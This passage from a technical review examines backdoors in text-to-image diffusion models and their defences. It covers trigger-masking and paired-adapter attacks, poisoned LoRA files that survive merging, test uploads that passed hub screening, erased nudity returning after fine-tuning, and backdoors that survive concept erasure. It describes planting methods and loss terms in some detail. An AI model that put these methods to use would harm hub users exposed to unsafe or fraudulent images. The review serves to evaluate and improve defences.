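MasqLoRA gets around the conflict by moving the trigger's vector before the denoiser sees it. If a is the trigger's vector, p the target's and n that of the harmless phrase, training adds the loss

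(1 − cos(a, p))² + (1 + cos(a, n))²

The first term draws "cool car" towards "cat", and the second pushes it away from "car". Both terms could reach zero only if "cat" and "car" pointed in opposite directions, so training ends in a compromise between them. The team also gave extra weight to the noisiest steps, where a picture's layout forms. The success rate was low without the added loss, but too much of it made plain "car" produce cats as well.

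At the chosen balance, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The CLIP score on harmless prompts was 31.42, compared with 32.36 for a clean adapter.

A further experiment comes much closer to the problem of benign prompts. Lyu and colleagues hid unsafe content in adapters for six artistic styles, such as oil painting and pixel art, and used a stock phrase about picture quality as the trigger. Across the six styles, the success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were:

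| Type of unsafe image | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Violence | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| Horror | 75.1% | 85.4% |
| Gore | 75.9% | 82.7% |
| Deformity | 78.1% | 88.1% |
| Self-harm | 79.4% | 84.1% |

Many people add such phrases out of habit, and Yuan and colleagues list "best quality" among the terms common in prompts. A user who wanted an oil painting could therefore set off the backdoor without any help from the attacker. But a trigger this common would probably also get the adapter reported quickly. Lyu and colleagues don't give the rate of unsafe pictures when the phrase is absent. On harmless requests, they measured only image quality and match to the prompt, neither of which would reveal an occasional obscene picture.

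Loading several of these adapters together weakened them. With four style adapters, success fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and the CLIP score on harmless prompts dropped from 30.6 to 23.4, so the pictures matched their prompts much less closely. With four object adapters, success was still 91.6%. Every adapter in the test was poisoned, so the results don't cover the typical case, in which a user loads one bad adapter with several clean ones.

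### Two adapters that are harmful only together

*LoRango* (September 2026) splits the backdoor between two adapter files. Each adapter does something useful by itself, such as adding a style, and the planted behaviour appears only when a user loads both. No trigger word is needed, so any prompt can then be affected.

One adapter adds a faint code, a vector c, to the numbers inside the denoiser. The other contains two branches that cancel each other unless the code is present. In simplified form, they add

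u · [φ(b + w·c) − φ(b)]

to a layer's output. Here φ is a curved function already built into the network, b is a roughly constant starting level, w is the direction in which the second adapter measures the code, and u is the planted change. Without the code, w·c is zero and the bracket vanishes. With a code from some other pair, w·c is close to zero and almost nothing happens.

The matched pair of adapters succeeded 97.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL. Either adapter alone triggered the behaviour in 2.8% to 4.6% of images, and clean adapters never did. Adding four unrelated adapters reduced success to between 87% and 99%, depending on the planted behaviour, so loading extra adapters offers little protection. The attack also succeeded 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX, but each figure comes from only 20 images.

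The researchers tested six categories of unsafe content with four kinds of planted change, generating 1,000 images for each combination. Seventeen of the 24 combinations reached a rate of at least 80%. The published table for this test has no rates for adapters loaded individually, so the 2.8% to 4.6% from the main experiment may not apply to nudity or gore.

The attack works only if the same person loads both files. Two adapters chosen at random from 100,000 would almost never be the matching pair. The attack would threaten many users only if both adapters were popular and people had a reason to use them together, and the study did not test whether that would happen.

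### Poisoned adapters that survive remixing

Hub users often merge adapters and upload the result, which could spread a backdoor to people who have never seen the original adapter. Chen, Li and colleagues designed their attack for this setting. During training, they repeatedly shifted the adapter's weights in the most damaging direction and trained it to work despite the shift, so that later changes by users would be less likely to break it.

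The June 2026 study covers two different threats. Ordinary words such as "sportswear" trigger the logos and fraudulent links, so unsuspecting users would see them. Sexual and bloody images appear only in response to a secret key, so in normal use only people who ask for them see them. Across five adapters, 84.8% to 99.2% of images generated with the key were sexual, and in a parallel test 90% to 100% were bloody.

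For benign prompts, the accidental rate matters more. When prompts contained an adapter's advertised style word but no key, the poisoned adapters produced up to 6 percentage points more sexual images than the clean originals. All of these rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from 50 images, so the largest increase would be about three images.

The team then merged one poisoned adapter with a clean one at different ratios:

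| Poisoned : clean | Sexual images with the key | Accidental sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 88.0% | 10% |
| 1 : 1 | 80.4% | 4% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 46.4% | 4% |

The accidental images came from prompts containing both adapters' normal style words. A 10% rate would be a serious nuisance to someone who wanted an oil painting, so it is odd that Chen, Li and colleagues describe it as too low to alert a casual user. One merge of two adapters is weak evidence, though.

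The study claims that a backdoor passes intact through five successive merges, like a virus. The attack succeeded 100% of the time after every merge, but the team tested this only with logos and fraudulent links. The merging method probably explains part of the result. When the researchers halved a poisoned adapter's strength, the success rate fell to nearly zero in most scenarios. Repeated averaging would have reduced the adapter's strength far below half, so the merges presumably added the adapters together and left the poisoned one close to full strength.

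The team kept the poisoned files private and deleted them after testing, so the study provides no evidence of such an adapter spreading in public. In a small pilot, uploads gained over 100 downloads within a day, which shows that an unknown uploader can attract users, but not that those users would merge the file and pass it on.

### Averaging whole checkpoints

Suppose that two checkpoints come from the same original W₀, and that fine-tuning changed it by Δ₁ in one and Δ₂ in the other. An equal merge gives

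W₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

A backdoor in Δ₁ is now at half strength, and Δ₂ may interfere with it. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this removes the backdoor. They merged pairs of small diffusion models in which one or both had a backdoor, using four attacks and two datasets. Plain averaging removed the backdoor completely in 10 of 14 cases and left it with a 0.2% success rate in another. In the other three, which all used an attack designed to survive merging, the success rate was 48% to 100%.

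The attacks that survived merging are less alarming than their success rates suggest. In the two cases with 100% success, the merged model's FID on normal pictures was about 430, far worse than the 46 to 50 for merges involving the other attacks on that dataset, so anyone who tried the model would see that something was badly wrong. A more elaborate merging method, which trains a new model to imitate both original models, was less secure. The same attack then succeeded at least 99% of the time with an FID of about 62, so the damage would be far easier to overlook.

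Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence that pulls suspicious parts of each parent back towards W₀. It stopped the attacks in all 14 cases, although picture quality on one dataset varied a lot. All of these models generate pictures without a prompt, and their triggers are patterns in the starting noise. A word-based backdoor in Stable Diffusion may not fade as readily under averaging as the backdoors in these small models, since the earlier attacks on encoders and cross-attention changed different weights.

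Merging could also make explicit pictures more common with no attacker involved. People merge models to combine what each has learned, so a general-purpose checkpoint averaged with one made for pornography would probably produce more nudity than before for a prompt like "a woman on a beach". None of these studies tested this by merging two clean text-to-image models and counting explicit pictures before and after.

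*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) offers a little indirect support, since models from Civitai produced more harmful images in its tests than models from Hugging Face. But the prompts apparently asked for harmful content, so the test measured how readily models produce it on request and did not isolate the effect of merging. A direct and inexpensive test would run everyday captions through the merged model and both its parents, then count the harmful images from each.

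### What an inspector can find in a file

Hubs would ideally catch a bad adapter before anyone downloads it. Yuan and colleagues came closest to doing this at scale, with a method called PAIA that needs neither the right prompt nor any generated pictures. An inspector takes example images of a concept, adds noise, and compares how well the model predicts that noise with and without the adapter:

D = ‖ε̂_adapted − ε‖² − ‖ε̂_base − ε‖²

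If the adapter has learned the concept, its error on those images drops and D is unusually low. Early steps depend heavily on the prompt, so the method excludes the adapter's changes to cross-attention from the calculation for those steps. A detector trained on unrelated images then tests whether the values are abnormal.

PAIA was right between 92.7% and 96.9% of the time on 690 adapters from Civitai. The concepts tested were celebrities, cartoon characters, and subjects from video games and films. Yuan and colleagues did not test for nudity or violence, which may well be harder to detect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can already draw naked people, so an adapter that ties nudity to an innocent phrase needn't improve the model's predictions on nude pictures.

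PAIA also requires the inspector to name a concept in advance. Once the reference data is ready, checking an adapter for one concept takes about 54 seconds, so checking 100,200 adapters would take roughly two months of continuous computing. PAIA handled adapters whose activating words were unrelated to their subject, but Yuan and colleagues left combinations of adapters and adapters built to evade inspection for later work.

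Lyu and colleagues suggest a test for hidden triggers. The inspector measures the similarity between "car" and "cool car" with and without the adapter. A clean adapter changes the similarity slightly, while MasqLoRA makes it drop sharply. The inspector has to try the right phrase, though common adjectives would be a sensible place to start.

A scanner that reads only an adapter's weights works without guessing which words trigger the planted content. Chen, Li and colleagues trained one, called PEFTGuard, on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters. In its best configurations, it caught all 50 poisoned test adapters but also flagged 16 of the 50 clean ones. When the planted content was a kind missing from its training data, the best version flagged 22 clean adapters. On a hub where nearly every file is clean, false alarms at that rate would overwhelm moderators.

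Better scanners of single files may not detect LoRango, because each adapter behaves almost exactly like a clean one and the harmful behaviour arises from their combination. The 100,200 adapters in Yuan and colleagues' collection could form about five billion pairs, and even without the many incompatible ones, there are far too many to test. A hub could check popular combinations, or test a merged file as if it were new, since it contains both adapters. Detectors that inspect prompts at run time don't help much either, because the prompt contains no trigger.

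### What people upload and request

The surveys of Civitai count material that people deliberately make or seek, and none looked for backdoors. Ghosh and colleagues classified 48% of the paid requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025 as not safe for work, including 47% of requests for adapters and 56% of requests for complete models. They counted a request if Civitai rated any of its example pictures R or above, starting at partial nudity and graphic violence, or if the text asked for such material. The weekly share passed half in September 2024.

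Of the 323 requests for pictures of real people, 289 targeted women. Only 24 were explicit, but an adapter made from someone's harmless photographs can produce explicit pictures of them if a user combines it with a suitable checkpoint.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted such files through Civitai's "Celebrity" tag and found that almost all are meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. This method misses files whose uploaders did not add the tag. Ghosh and colleagues cite nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, 96% of them of women, with almost 15 million downloads in total. They also describe an earlier survey of 87,000 models and 2 million images, in which Wei and colleagues found that makers of abusive content often become prominent on the site.

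These numbers show that explicit material makes up a large part of what circulates on Civitai, and therefore of what people may mix into other models. They don't measure how often a file described as harmless produces an obscene picture from a benign prompt.

### What the hubs screen for

Civitai's rules mostly concern pictures and subjects. The site sorts images into five levels, from PG to XXX, and lets users blur the explicit ones. It banned paid requests for pictures of real people in August 2024 and extended the stricter policy to the whole site in May 2025. Ghosh and colleagues found such requests afterwards. During their study, 10 of the 24 explicit requests lacked a notice reminding users that only work-safe pictures of real people were allowed.

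Chen, Li and colleagues tested how model hubs screen files by uploading poisoned adapters to Civitai and a similar hub, Liblib. All the adapters passed and worked in the hubs' own online generators. According to the team, the hubs review the preview pictures that uploaders supply and compare file hashes to catch reposted work, but they don't inspect the weights for hidden behaviour. A malware scan would not detect this behaviour either, since the adapters contain only numbers.

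The test uploads were private, contained logos and links instead of sexual content, and stayed up only briefly, so later scans or user complaints had no chance to catch them. Both hubs acknowledged the team's report but did not describe any planned fix. The study did not cover Hugging Face.

One proposal is for hubs to edit adapters when they are uploaded. *LoRAShield*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), changes an adapter's cross-attention weights so that it no longer supports content its owner has ruled out. The edit takes about 14 seconds and needs no training images. The method is meant for honest owners who fear that strangers will misuse their work. A hub could in principle apply it to every upload, but the underlying checkpoint could still generate everything it could before, and a second adapter could bring the unwanted content back.

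## Erased content that returns after later fine-tuning

Editing adapters doesn't change the underlying checkpoint, so developers also use concept erasure to remove unwanted content, such as nudity, from the checkpoint itself. This costs far less than filtering the data and training again. But many users fine-tune the models they download, and several studies since 2024 have found that this can bring erased content back, even when every new picture is harmless. This is called concept resurgence. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that the problem also affects companies that fine-tune models for customers, because the companies' safeguards don't reliably prevent it.

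### How erasure can leave a concept behind

The best-known method is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs only the concept's name and works like guidance in reverse. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise with the word "nudity" as the prompt and with an empty prompt, and the program computes

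target = empty − η · (prompted − empty)

with η above 0. It then trains the edited model to output this target whenever it receives the word, so that asking for nudity steers the picture away from it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes two versions. One retrains only the cross-attention layers and suits painting styles, which depend on a name in the prompt. The other retrains the remaining layers and suits nudity, which can appear without the word.

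Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD's removal of content as permanent, even against users with access to the weights. But ESD trains the model's response to particular words, and *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found that it often failed to remove nudity, perhaps because people can describe nudity in many other ways.

UCE (Unified Concept Editing), a later method from some of the same researchers, involves no training. It rewrites the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers in a single calculation, replacing each matrix W with the W′ that minimises

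Σ‖W′a − Wb‖² + Σ‖W′x − Wx‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

Here a runs over the vectors for phrases to erase, b is the vector for a harmless replacement, and x runs over phrases that should keep their meaning. This is essentially the EvilEdit attack used for protection. Wang and colleagues used EvilEdit to make "beautiful cat" produce a zebra, and a developer might use UCE to make a celebrity's name produce an unspecified person. The edit leaves the rest of the denoiser, which generates most of the image, unchanged, so a prompt that describes the same thing in unlisted words may still produce it.

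MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) combines a matrix edit with training. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, each word's vector includes information from the words before it, so the vector for "action" in "a pose of Iron Man in action" carries some trace of the character. MACE edits the matrices so that the surrounding words are processed as if the prompt had named something more general, then trains LoRA adapters to suppress the attention that the concept still receives. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Unstable Unlearning* that MACE is more fragile than UCE because it doesn't redirect the name itself and relies partly on training, which later training can undo.

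Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason in *GIFT*. A network's inner layers contain at least as much information about the prompt as its output does, and can contain more. Training that suppresses only the output may therefore leave the model's internal representation of nudity largely intact.

### Fine-tuning on other pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 across four tasks: removing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object, and unsafe content. They then fine-tuned each model on pictures from the same broad category that excluded the erased concepts. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned on pictures of ten others.

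The scores below are the shares of test images in which software found the erased content, before and after the fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
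| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.355 | Not measured |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

SDD has no score for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to draw anything. Iron Man returned less often, in at most 37% of images.

UCE had erased little unsafe content before fine-tuning, so its apparent stability there is not very impressive. The test used I2P prompts that had produced inappropriate images at least 70% of the time, so the original model would presumably score above 0.7, and UCE had reduced that only to 0.649. It had erased nearly all the celebrity content, which stayed erased after fine-tuning. This difference makes sense because UCE redirects names, and violence has no single name to redirect. MACE's result on unsafe content is more encouraging because its score started much lower and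 its small rise is within the margin of error.

The experiment is weaker evidence about unsafe images than it appears from the table. "Unsafe" here means self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, so the scores don't cover nudity. The fine-tuning images for this task came from I2P prompts that had produced no flagged images in ten tries. Schramowski and colleagues built I2P by searching for unsafe keywords, so images from even its mildest prompts are closer to the erased material than holiday photographs would be.

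The team also generated its celebrity pictures instead of using photographs. If the original Stable Diffusion generated them, training on them would pull the erased model back towards its old behaviour more strongly than training on a user's own photographs would. Still, in one test with MACE, just 20 training steps brought back erased celebrities, and the team's simplified mathematical model suggests that some resurgence should be expected.

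### An erased car in a picture of an airplane

In the object experiments, some models produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else. One model, with cars erased but airplanes retained, produced a car when asked for an airplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental resurgence. It is the part of their study closest to benign prompts, because the user never mentioned the erased concept.

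Erased content rarely returned after later fine-tuning. Across 2,000 prompts, the highest rate was 0.77%, for SDD after five objects were erased. MACE reached 0.40% and UCE 0.37%, ESD stayed at or below 0.02%, and the other three methods showed none. The reported rates cover only objects, so they are not evidence that nudity or violence would return in the same way.

The comparison was also with the erased model before fine-tuning, not with the original. The original model may well have sometimes put a car beside an airplane, since airports are full of vehicles. Some incidental resurgence could therefore be a return to the original model's ordinary behavior.

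The same reasoning suggests a rough limit on the danger to people who use benign prompts. A model that recovered everything it had lost would probably behave much like the original, and Qu and colleagues flagged only 0.27% of the images Stable Diffusion generated from everyday captions. The risk would be far greater for prompts that the original handled badly, such as "japanese body", especially if the user had chosen an erased model to avoid such pictures.

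### Four pictures of one dog

*Erased but Recoverable*, from November 2026, tested whether erased nudity returns after fine-tuning on unrelated data. The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught each erased model to draw a particular dog from four pictures. They used DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, a personalisation method that changes a smaller part of the model. The table gives the share of test prompts that produced nudity.

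| Method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

ResAlign and the team's own method, SHACE, are designed to stop erased content from returning after fine-tuning. With the other methods, the model probably kept its ability to generate naked people after erasure, because four pictures of a dog can't teach it that. Co-Erasing is the clearest example, since it had almost eliminated nudity, but much of it returned after fine-tuning on the dog pictures.

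UCE's rate roughly doubled, which contradicts its reputation for stability. It had removed more in this test than in Suriyakumar and colleagues' test of unsafe content, so more could return. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the two studies also erased different things and fine-tuned in different ways.

The absolute rates call for some caution because the detector counts bare feet and armpits as failures. The increases are more reliable because the same rule applied before and after fine-tuning. Some of the test prompts were fairly innocent, such as a request for a fashion portrait of a young woman, but others asked for paintings of women's bodies, where nudity would be unsurprising.

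### Five thousand everyday pictures

The SPQR benchmark covers a wider range of harmless fine-tuning. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) applied eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the resulting models on about 5,000 everyday captioned photographs, on captions translated into Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, and on artistic and medical pictures. They retrained either the whole denoiser, only the cross-attention layers, or a LoRA adapter. They also replaced Q16, the unsafe-content detector that Suriyakumar and colleagues had used, because of doubts about its reliability. In a check against human raters on 250 images, the replacement wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe images and missed about 11% of the unsafe ones.

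After full retraining on the everyday photographs, RECE was the most robust method, followed by UCE. RECE builds on UCE by searching for other vectors that still produce the erased concept and editing those too. Forget-Me-Not and AdvUnlearn were the least robust. For most methods, including ESD, UCE and RECE, training on translated captions weakened the erasure more than training on English ones. This may be because Stable Diffusion learned mainly from English captions, so unfamiliar text forces larger changes to its weights. LoRA usually weakened the erasure less than full retraining did, although UCE was among the exceptions.

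It is harder to tell how much unsafe content came back. SPQR defines robustness as

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

where Δ is the rise in the share of harmful images, so a model that doesn't change should score 0.5. The published scores don't fit this formula. SalUn produced harmful images only 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning, so even a fall to zero could not lift its score above about 0.55, but the paper gives it 0.726 after full retraining and 1.000 after LoRA. The text also gives RECE an overall score of 0.608, while the table has 0.956. The rankings may still be informative, but the scores can't be converted into rates of unsafe images.

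In the same study, FID improved for all eleven methods after fine-tuning, and pictures matched their prompts as well as before or better. This simpler result may matter more in practice, because a developer who checked only those two scores would conclude that the update had gone well. Alam and colleagues give the plausible example of a company that erases nudity and later fine-tunes the model on classical sculpture or beach photographs.

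### Putting the content back on purpose

Someone who wants the erased content back can fine-tune the model on pictures that show it. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments in which very brief fine-tuning on harmful pictures largely restored a model's ability to produce them. Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned a model treated with ESD on a small set of pornographic images, and it quickly produced explicit pictures again. They also found that restoring Van Gogh's style to a model from which it had been erased was about as easy as fine-tuning an ordinary model on that style.

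These results don't show as clearly as the dog pictures do that erasure hides a concept without removing it, because explicit training images can also teach a model something new. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* reports that fine-tuning on such images also makes models unsafe when developers had cleaned the original training data. A model trained without any images of nudity could presumably learn to generate it too, though perhaps more slowly.

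People who restore nudity for their own use get the pictures they want, but other users are at risk if someone uploads the restored model and still describes it as safe. The hubs' checks on previews and file hashes would be unlikely to catch the change.

### Erasure designed to last

ResAlign, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, rehearses the later fine-tuning while it erases. If θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, it minimises

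harm(θ) + α · change(θ) + β · [harm(θ′) − harm(θ)]

The middle term limits how far the model's responses to ordinary prompts drift from the original model's. The last term penalises any harm that the simulated fine-tuning brings back. Tracking every step of that fine-tuning would take far too much memory, so the team assumes that the weights stay close to where they started and uses an approximation that needs less. The team also varies the data, methods and settings of the simulation so that the protection holds for more than one kind of user.

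In the dog test, fine-tuning raised nudity by at most two percentage points in the model treated with ResAlign. But before fine-tuning, ResAlign had removed less nudity than Co-Erasing or SHACE, and its images had a worse FID score (36.96, compared with 33.13 for SHACE). These figures come from the team promoting SHACE, which also tested ResAlign on guns with two less common fine-tuning methods. The rate of gun images rose from 4% to 12% with one method and 14% with the other.

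SHACE controls where in the network the erasure happens. Attention layers contain parallel units called heads, and the researchers found that some heads barely change when users fine-tune an ordinary model. In erased models, later fine-tuning tends to move those heads back towards their original behaviour. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure and makes its changes elsewhere.

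The method works well in *Erased but Recoverable*, but the paper's explanation for why it works is less well supported. In a test on guns, the rate of gun images rose from zero to 34% after DreamBooth when erasure was done without frozen heads. Freezing the 30 most stable heads held the rate to 6%, while freezing 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, held it to 4%. The choice of heads mattered only for prompts that software had optimised to defeat the erasure, which succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads frozen and about 40% of the time with the others.

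SHACE doesn't seem to stop people from using the model, which learned the dog about as well as an unerased model did. However, developers have to repeat the search for stable heads for every new base model. Optimised prompts also still produced nudity 26% of the time after DreamBooth. The researchers say that neither SHACE nor any similar method can guarantee protection against someone who trains directly on the erased concept.

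GIFT is designed to block harmful fine-tuning. It alternates between training the model normally on safe images and training it to fail on harmful ones. For the harmful images, it increases the model's error and pushes the values in its inner layers towards random noise. An earlier defence, IMMA, also blocked harmful fine-tuning but badly damaged the model's ability to generate and learn harmless content. Abdalla and colleagues found that GIFT preserved much more of that ability. When they tried to fine-tune the model to produce pornography again, it produced noise or failed images.

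GIFT's evidence on explicit content consists mainly of sample pictures, so it gives no rate to compare with ResAlign's or SHACE's. In the Van Gogh test, the protection held for a while, then the model began to copy individual training pictures, though it could not apply the style to new subjects. For pornography, such copying would still be a failure. GIFT also needs a representative set of the unsafe images, which rules it out for abuse imagery that developers are not allowed to possess. So far it has protected against only one concept at a time, and the team warns that it can spoil safe pictures that look similar to the unsafe ones. With nudity, that could include many ordinary pictures of people.

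## Backdoors planted before erasure

A developer who erases nudity from a downloaded checkpoint may be working on a model that someone has already tampered with. In *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025; final version presented at ICML 2026), Grebe, Braun and colleagues tested whether erasure also removes the tampering. They tied a trigger to a concept, ran a standard erasure method, and found that the trigger often still brought the concept back. They call such a link an erasure evasion backdoor.

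The trigger in the main tests was a random string of letters, which people are unlikely to type by accident, so the person who gets the unsafe picture usually wants it. An attacker could choose more ordinary words, though. In the celebrity tests, an invented personal name worked about as well as the random string.

### Four points of entry

One attack poisons the training data. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on captioned pictures, 1% of which showed the target concept with the trigger in the caption. Training was otherwise normal, so this attacker only has to get captioned pictures into someone else's dataset.

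The other three attacks change the weights directly. Two of them reuse earlier methods. One uses Struppek and colleagues' attack on the text encoder, which gives the trigger nearly the same vector as the target. The other uses Wang and colleagues' EvilEdit, which gives the trigger the target's keys and values in cross-attention.

The last attack is the team's own design and alters the whole denoiser. Training pushes the altered model, when given the trigger, to predict the same noise that a frozen copy of the original model predicts for the target concept. A second loss term discourages changes to the predictions for other concepts, and a third does the same for the empty prompt, which guidance uses at every step. Without the third term, FID on everyday captions rose from about 40 to 59.

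The celebrity backdoors, which used all three terms, left normal pictures almost unchanged. For nudity, the team dropped the second term because it is hard to say which harmless concepts are close to nudity. A nudity backdoor may therefore damage ordinary pictures of people more than the celebrity backdoors did.

### Erasure methods that expect an attacker

The study covers ESD, UCE and MACE, along with three methods designed to resist attacks. The latter three search for inputs that bring the erased concept back, then erase those as well.

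RECE begins with UCE's edit, after which the vector c for "nudity" no longer produces its old keys and values. It then finds another vector v that still does, by minimising

Σ‖W′v − Wc‖² + λ‖v‖²

where W and W′ are the cross-attention matrices before and after the edit, and the sum runs over all of them. The second term keeps v small, since erasing a large vector damages unrelated pictures. This problem has an exact solution, so the program can find v, erase it and repeat the cycle within about three seconds. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, counted 66 exposed body parts on the full I2P set after RECE, compared with 186 after UCE and 646 for the original model.

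*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged and adds a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The erasers learn from ESD's reversed guidance. They also train against extra prompt vectors, learned at the same time, that make the concept reappear. A penalty discourages each eraser from changing parts of the image that are mostly unrelated to the erased word.

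Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use similar adversarial training but retrain the text encoder. Their method, AdvUnlearn, also trains on 243 harmless prompts to preserve the model's ability to generate normal pictures. An attack that optimises the wording of prompts succeeded 21% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 73% against ESD.

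Grebe and colleagues used a faster version of AdvUnlearn, which stops somewhat fewer of those prompt attacks, and gave RECELER a tenth of its recommended training. The slower version of AdvUnlearn and a fully trained RECELER might resist backdoors better, although longer training with RECELER also degrades other images more.

### The nudity test

The team put the trigger in front of each of the 931 I2P prompts in the sexual category and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6. The columns after the first show the counts when the attack preceded erasure.

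| Erasure method | No attack | Training data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Whole denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83 | 262 | 137 | 484 | 897 |
| ESD | 197 | 126 | 218 | 765 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 54 | 107 | 43 | 315 |
| RECE | 52 | 333 | 92 | 52 | 819 |
| RECELER | 34 | 156 | 7 | 29 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 | 63 | 38 | 38 |
| Average | 72 | 156 | 104 | 235 | 503 |

The average rose sevenfold, from 72 to 503, mostly because of UCE, ESD and RECE, which account for 84% of the body parts in the last column. RECE is the worst case, since it looked nearly clean without an attack and its count then rose almost sixteenfold. AdvUnlearn's count never exceeded 63. RECELER's count almost quadrupled under the deepest attack but stayed below ESD's count without an attack.

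Poisoning 1% of the training data roughly doubled the average, but the effects were very uneven, and the count fell for ESD and AdvUnlearn. The team found this surprising and did not explain it.

Three counts in the last column are higher than the 646 that Gong and colleagues found for unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 on all of I2P, which has five times as many prompts. The comparison is loose because the two teams may have used different settings, but it suggests that the trigger does more than undo the erasure. It seems to act like an explicit request added to the prompt.

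These prompts were already likely to produce nudity, so the test doesn't show what the trigger would do to a benign prompt such as "a photo of a cat". One image can contain several exposed body parts, so the counts can't be converted into a share of images.

### Why some links survive

Each of the weight attacks makes the trigger equivalent to the erased word from some point in the model onwards. Erasure tends to remove both if it acts after that point, but may remove only one if it acts at that point or earlier, where the two inputs still differ.

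In the text-encoder attack, the encoder gives the trigger and the target nearly the same vector, so any method that changes how the denoiser responds to that vector also disables the trigger. In the celebrity tests, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time after erasure with UCE, ESD, RECE and RECELER, but 44% of the time after erasure with AdvUnlearn, which retrains the encoder.

The cross-attention attack succeeded 69% of the time against UCE, which edits the same matrices. UCE calculates its edit from the vector for the celebrity's name, so it barely affects the trigger, which has a different vector. RECE also edits those matrices but cut the success rate to zero, presumably because it searches for any vector that still produces the old keys and values, and the attack had created one.

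This account doesn't explain why the trigger for the cross-attention backdoor worked only 8% of the time for celebrities after AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn doesn't change cross-attention, so the backdoor should have survived. Retraining the encoder probably also shifts the trigger's vector, which must stay unchanged for this attack to work.

The deepest attack matches only the final noise prediction. The trigger doesn't have to produce the target's keys and values anywhere, so RECE's search is unlikely to find it. The link between trigger and target also runs through many layers, so editing one set of weights leaves much of it intact. RECELER and AdvUnlearn compare noise predictions when they search, which may be why they worked better against the nudity backdoor. Consistent with this, training the backdoor for longer eventually made it less effective against RECELER. Grebe and colleagues suspect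 that a stronger link is easier for RECELER's search to find.

They conclude that changes spread over more weights are harder to erase. This is plausible, but the attacks also differ in what they train the model to do, and no experiment varied only how widely the changes were spread. Fine-tuning on poisoned data presumably also changed weights throughout the denoiser, yet that backdoor was generally less persistent.

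### Celebrities and objects

The celebrity test covered ten people, and a face classifier judged 250 trigger images for each model. The object test used ten classes, such as birds and ships, and a classifier that always picks one of the ten, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. The first two columns below show how often the trigger produced the erased target after the deepest attack. The last column shows how often the face classifier recognised other celebrities after the same erasure on a clean model, compared with 91.6% before erasure.

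| Erasure method | Erased celebrity | Erased object | Other celebrities, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 82.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| ESD | 55.0% | 70.8% | 83.9% |
| MACE | 49.2% | 73.5% | 91.3% |
| RECE | 79.7% | 94.4% | 70.9% |
| RECELER | 19.0% | 34.9% | 67.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 57.1% | 61.6% | 91.7% |

AdvUnlearn did well on nudity but not on other concepts. On objects, even the simple text-encoder attack succeeded against it 83% of the time. RECELER resisted the deepest attack best in both tests, but it and RECE made many other celebrities unrecognisable.

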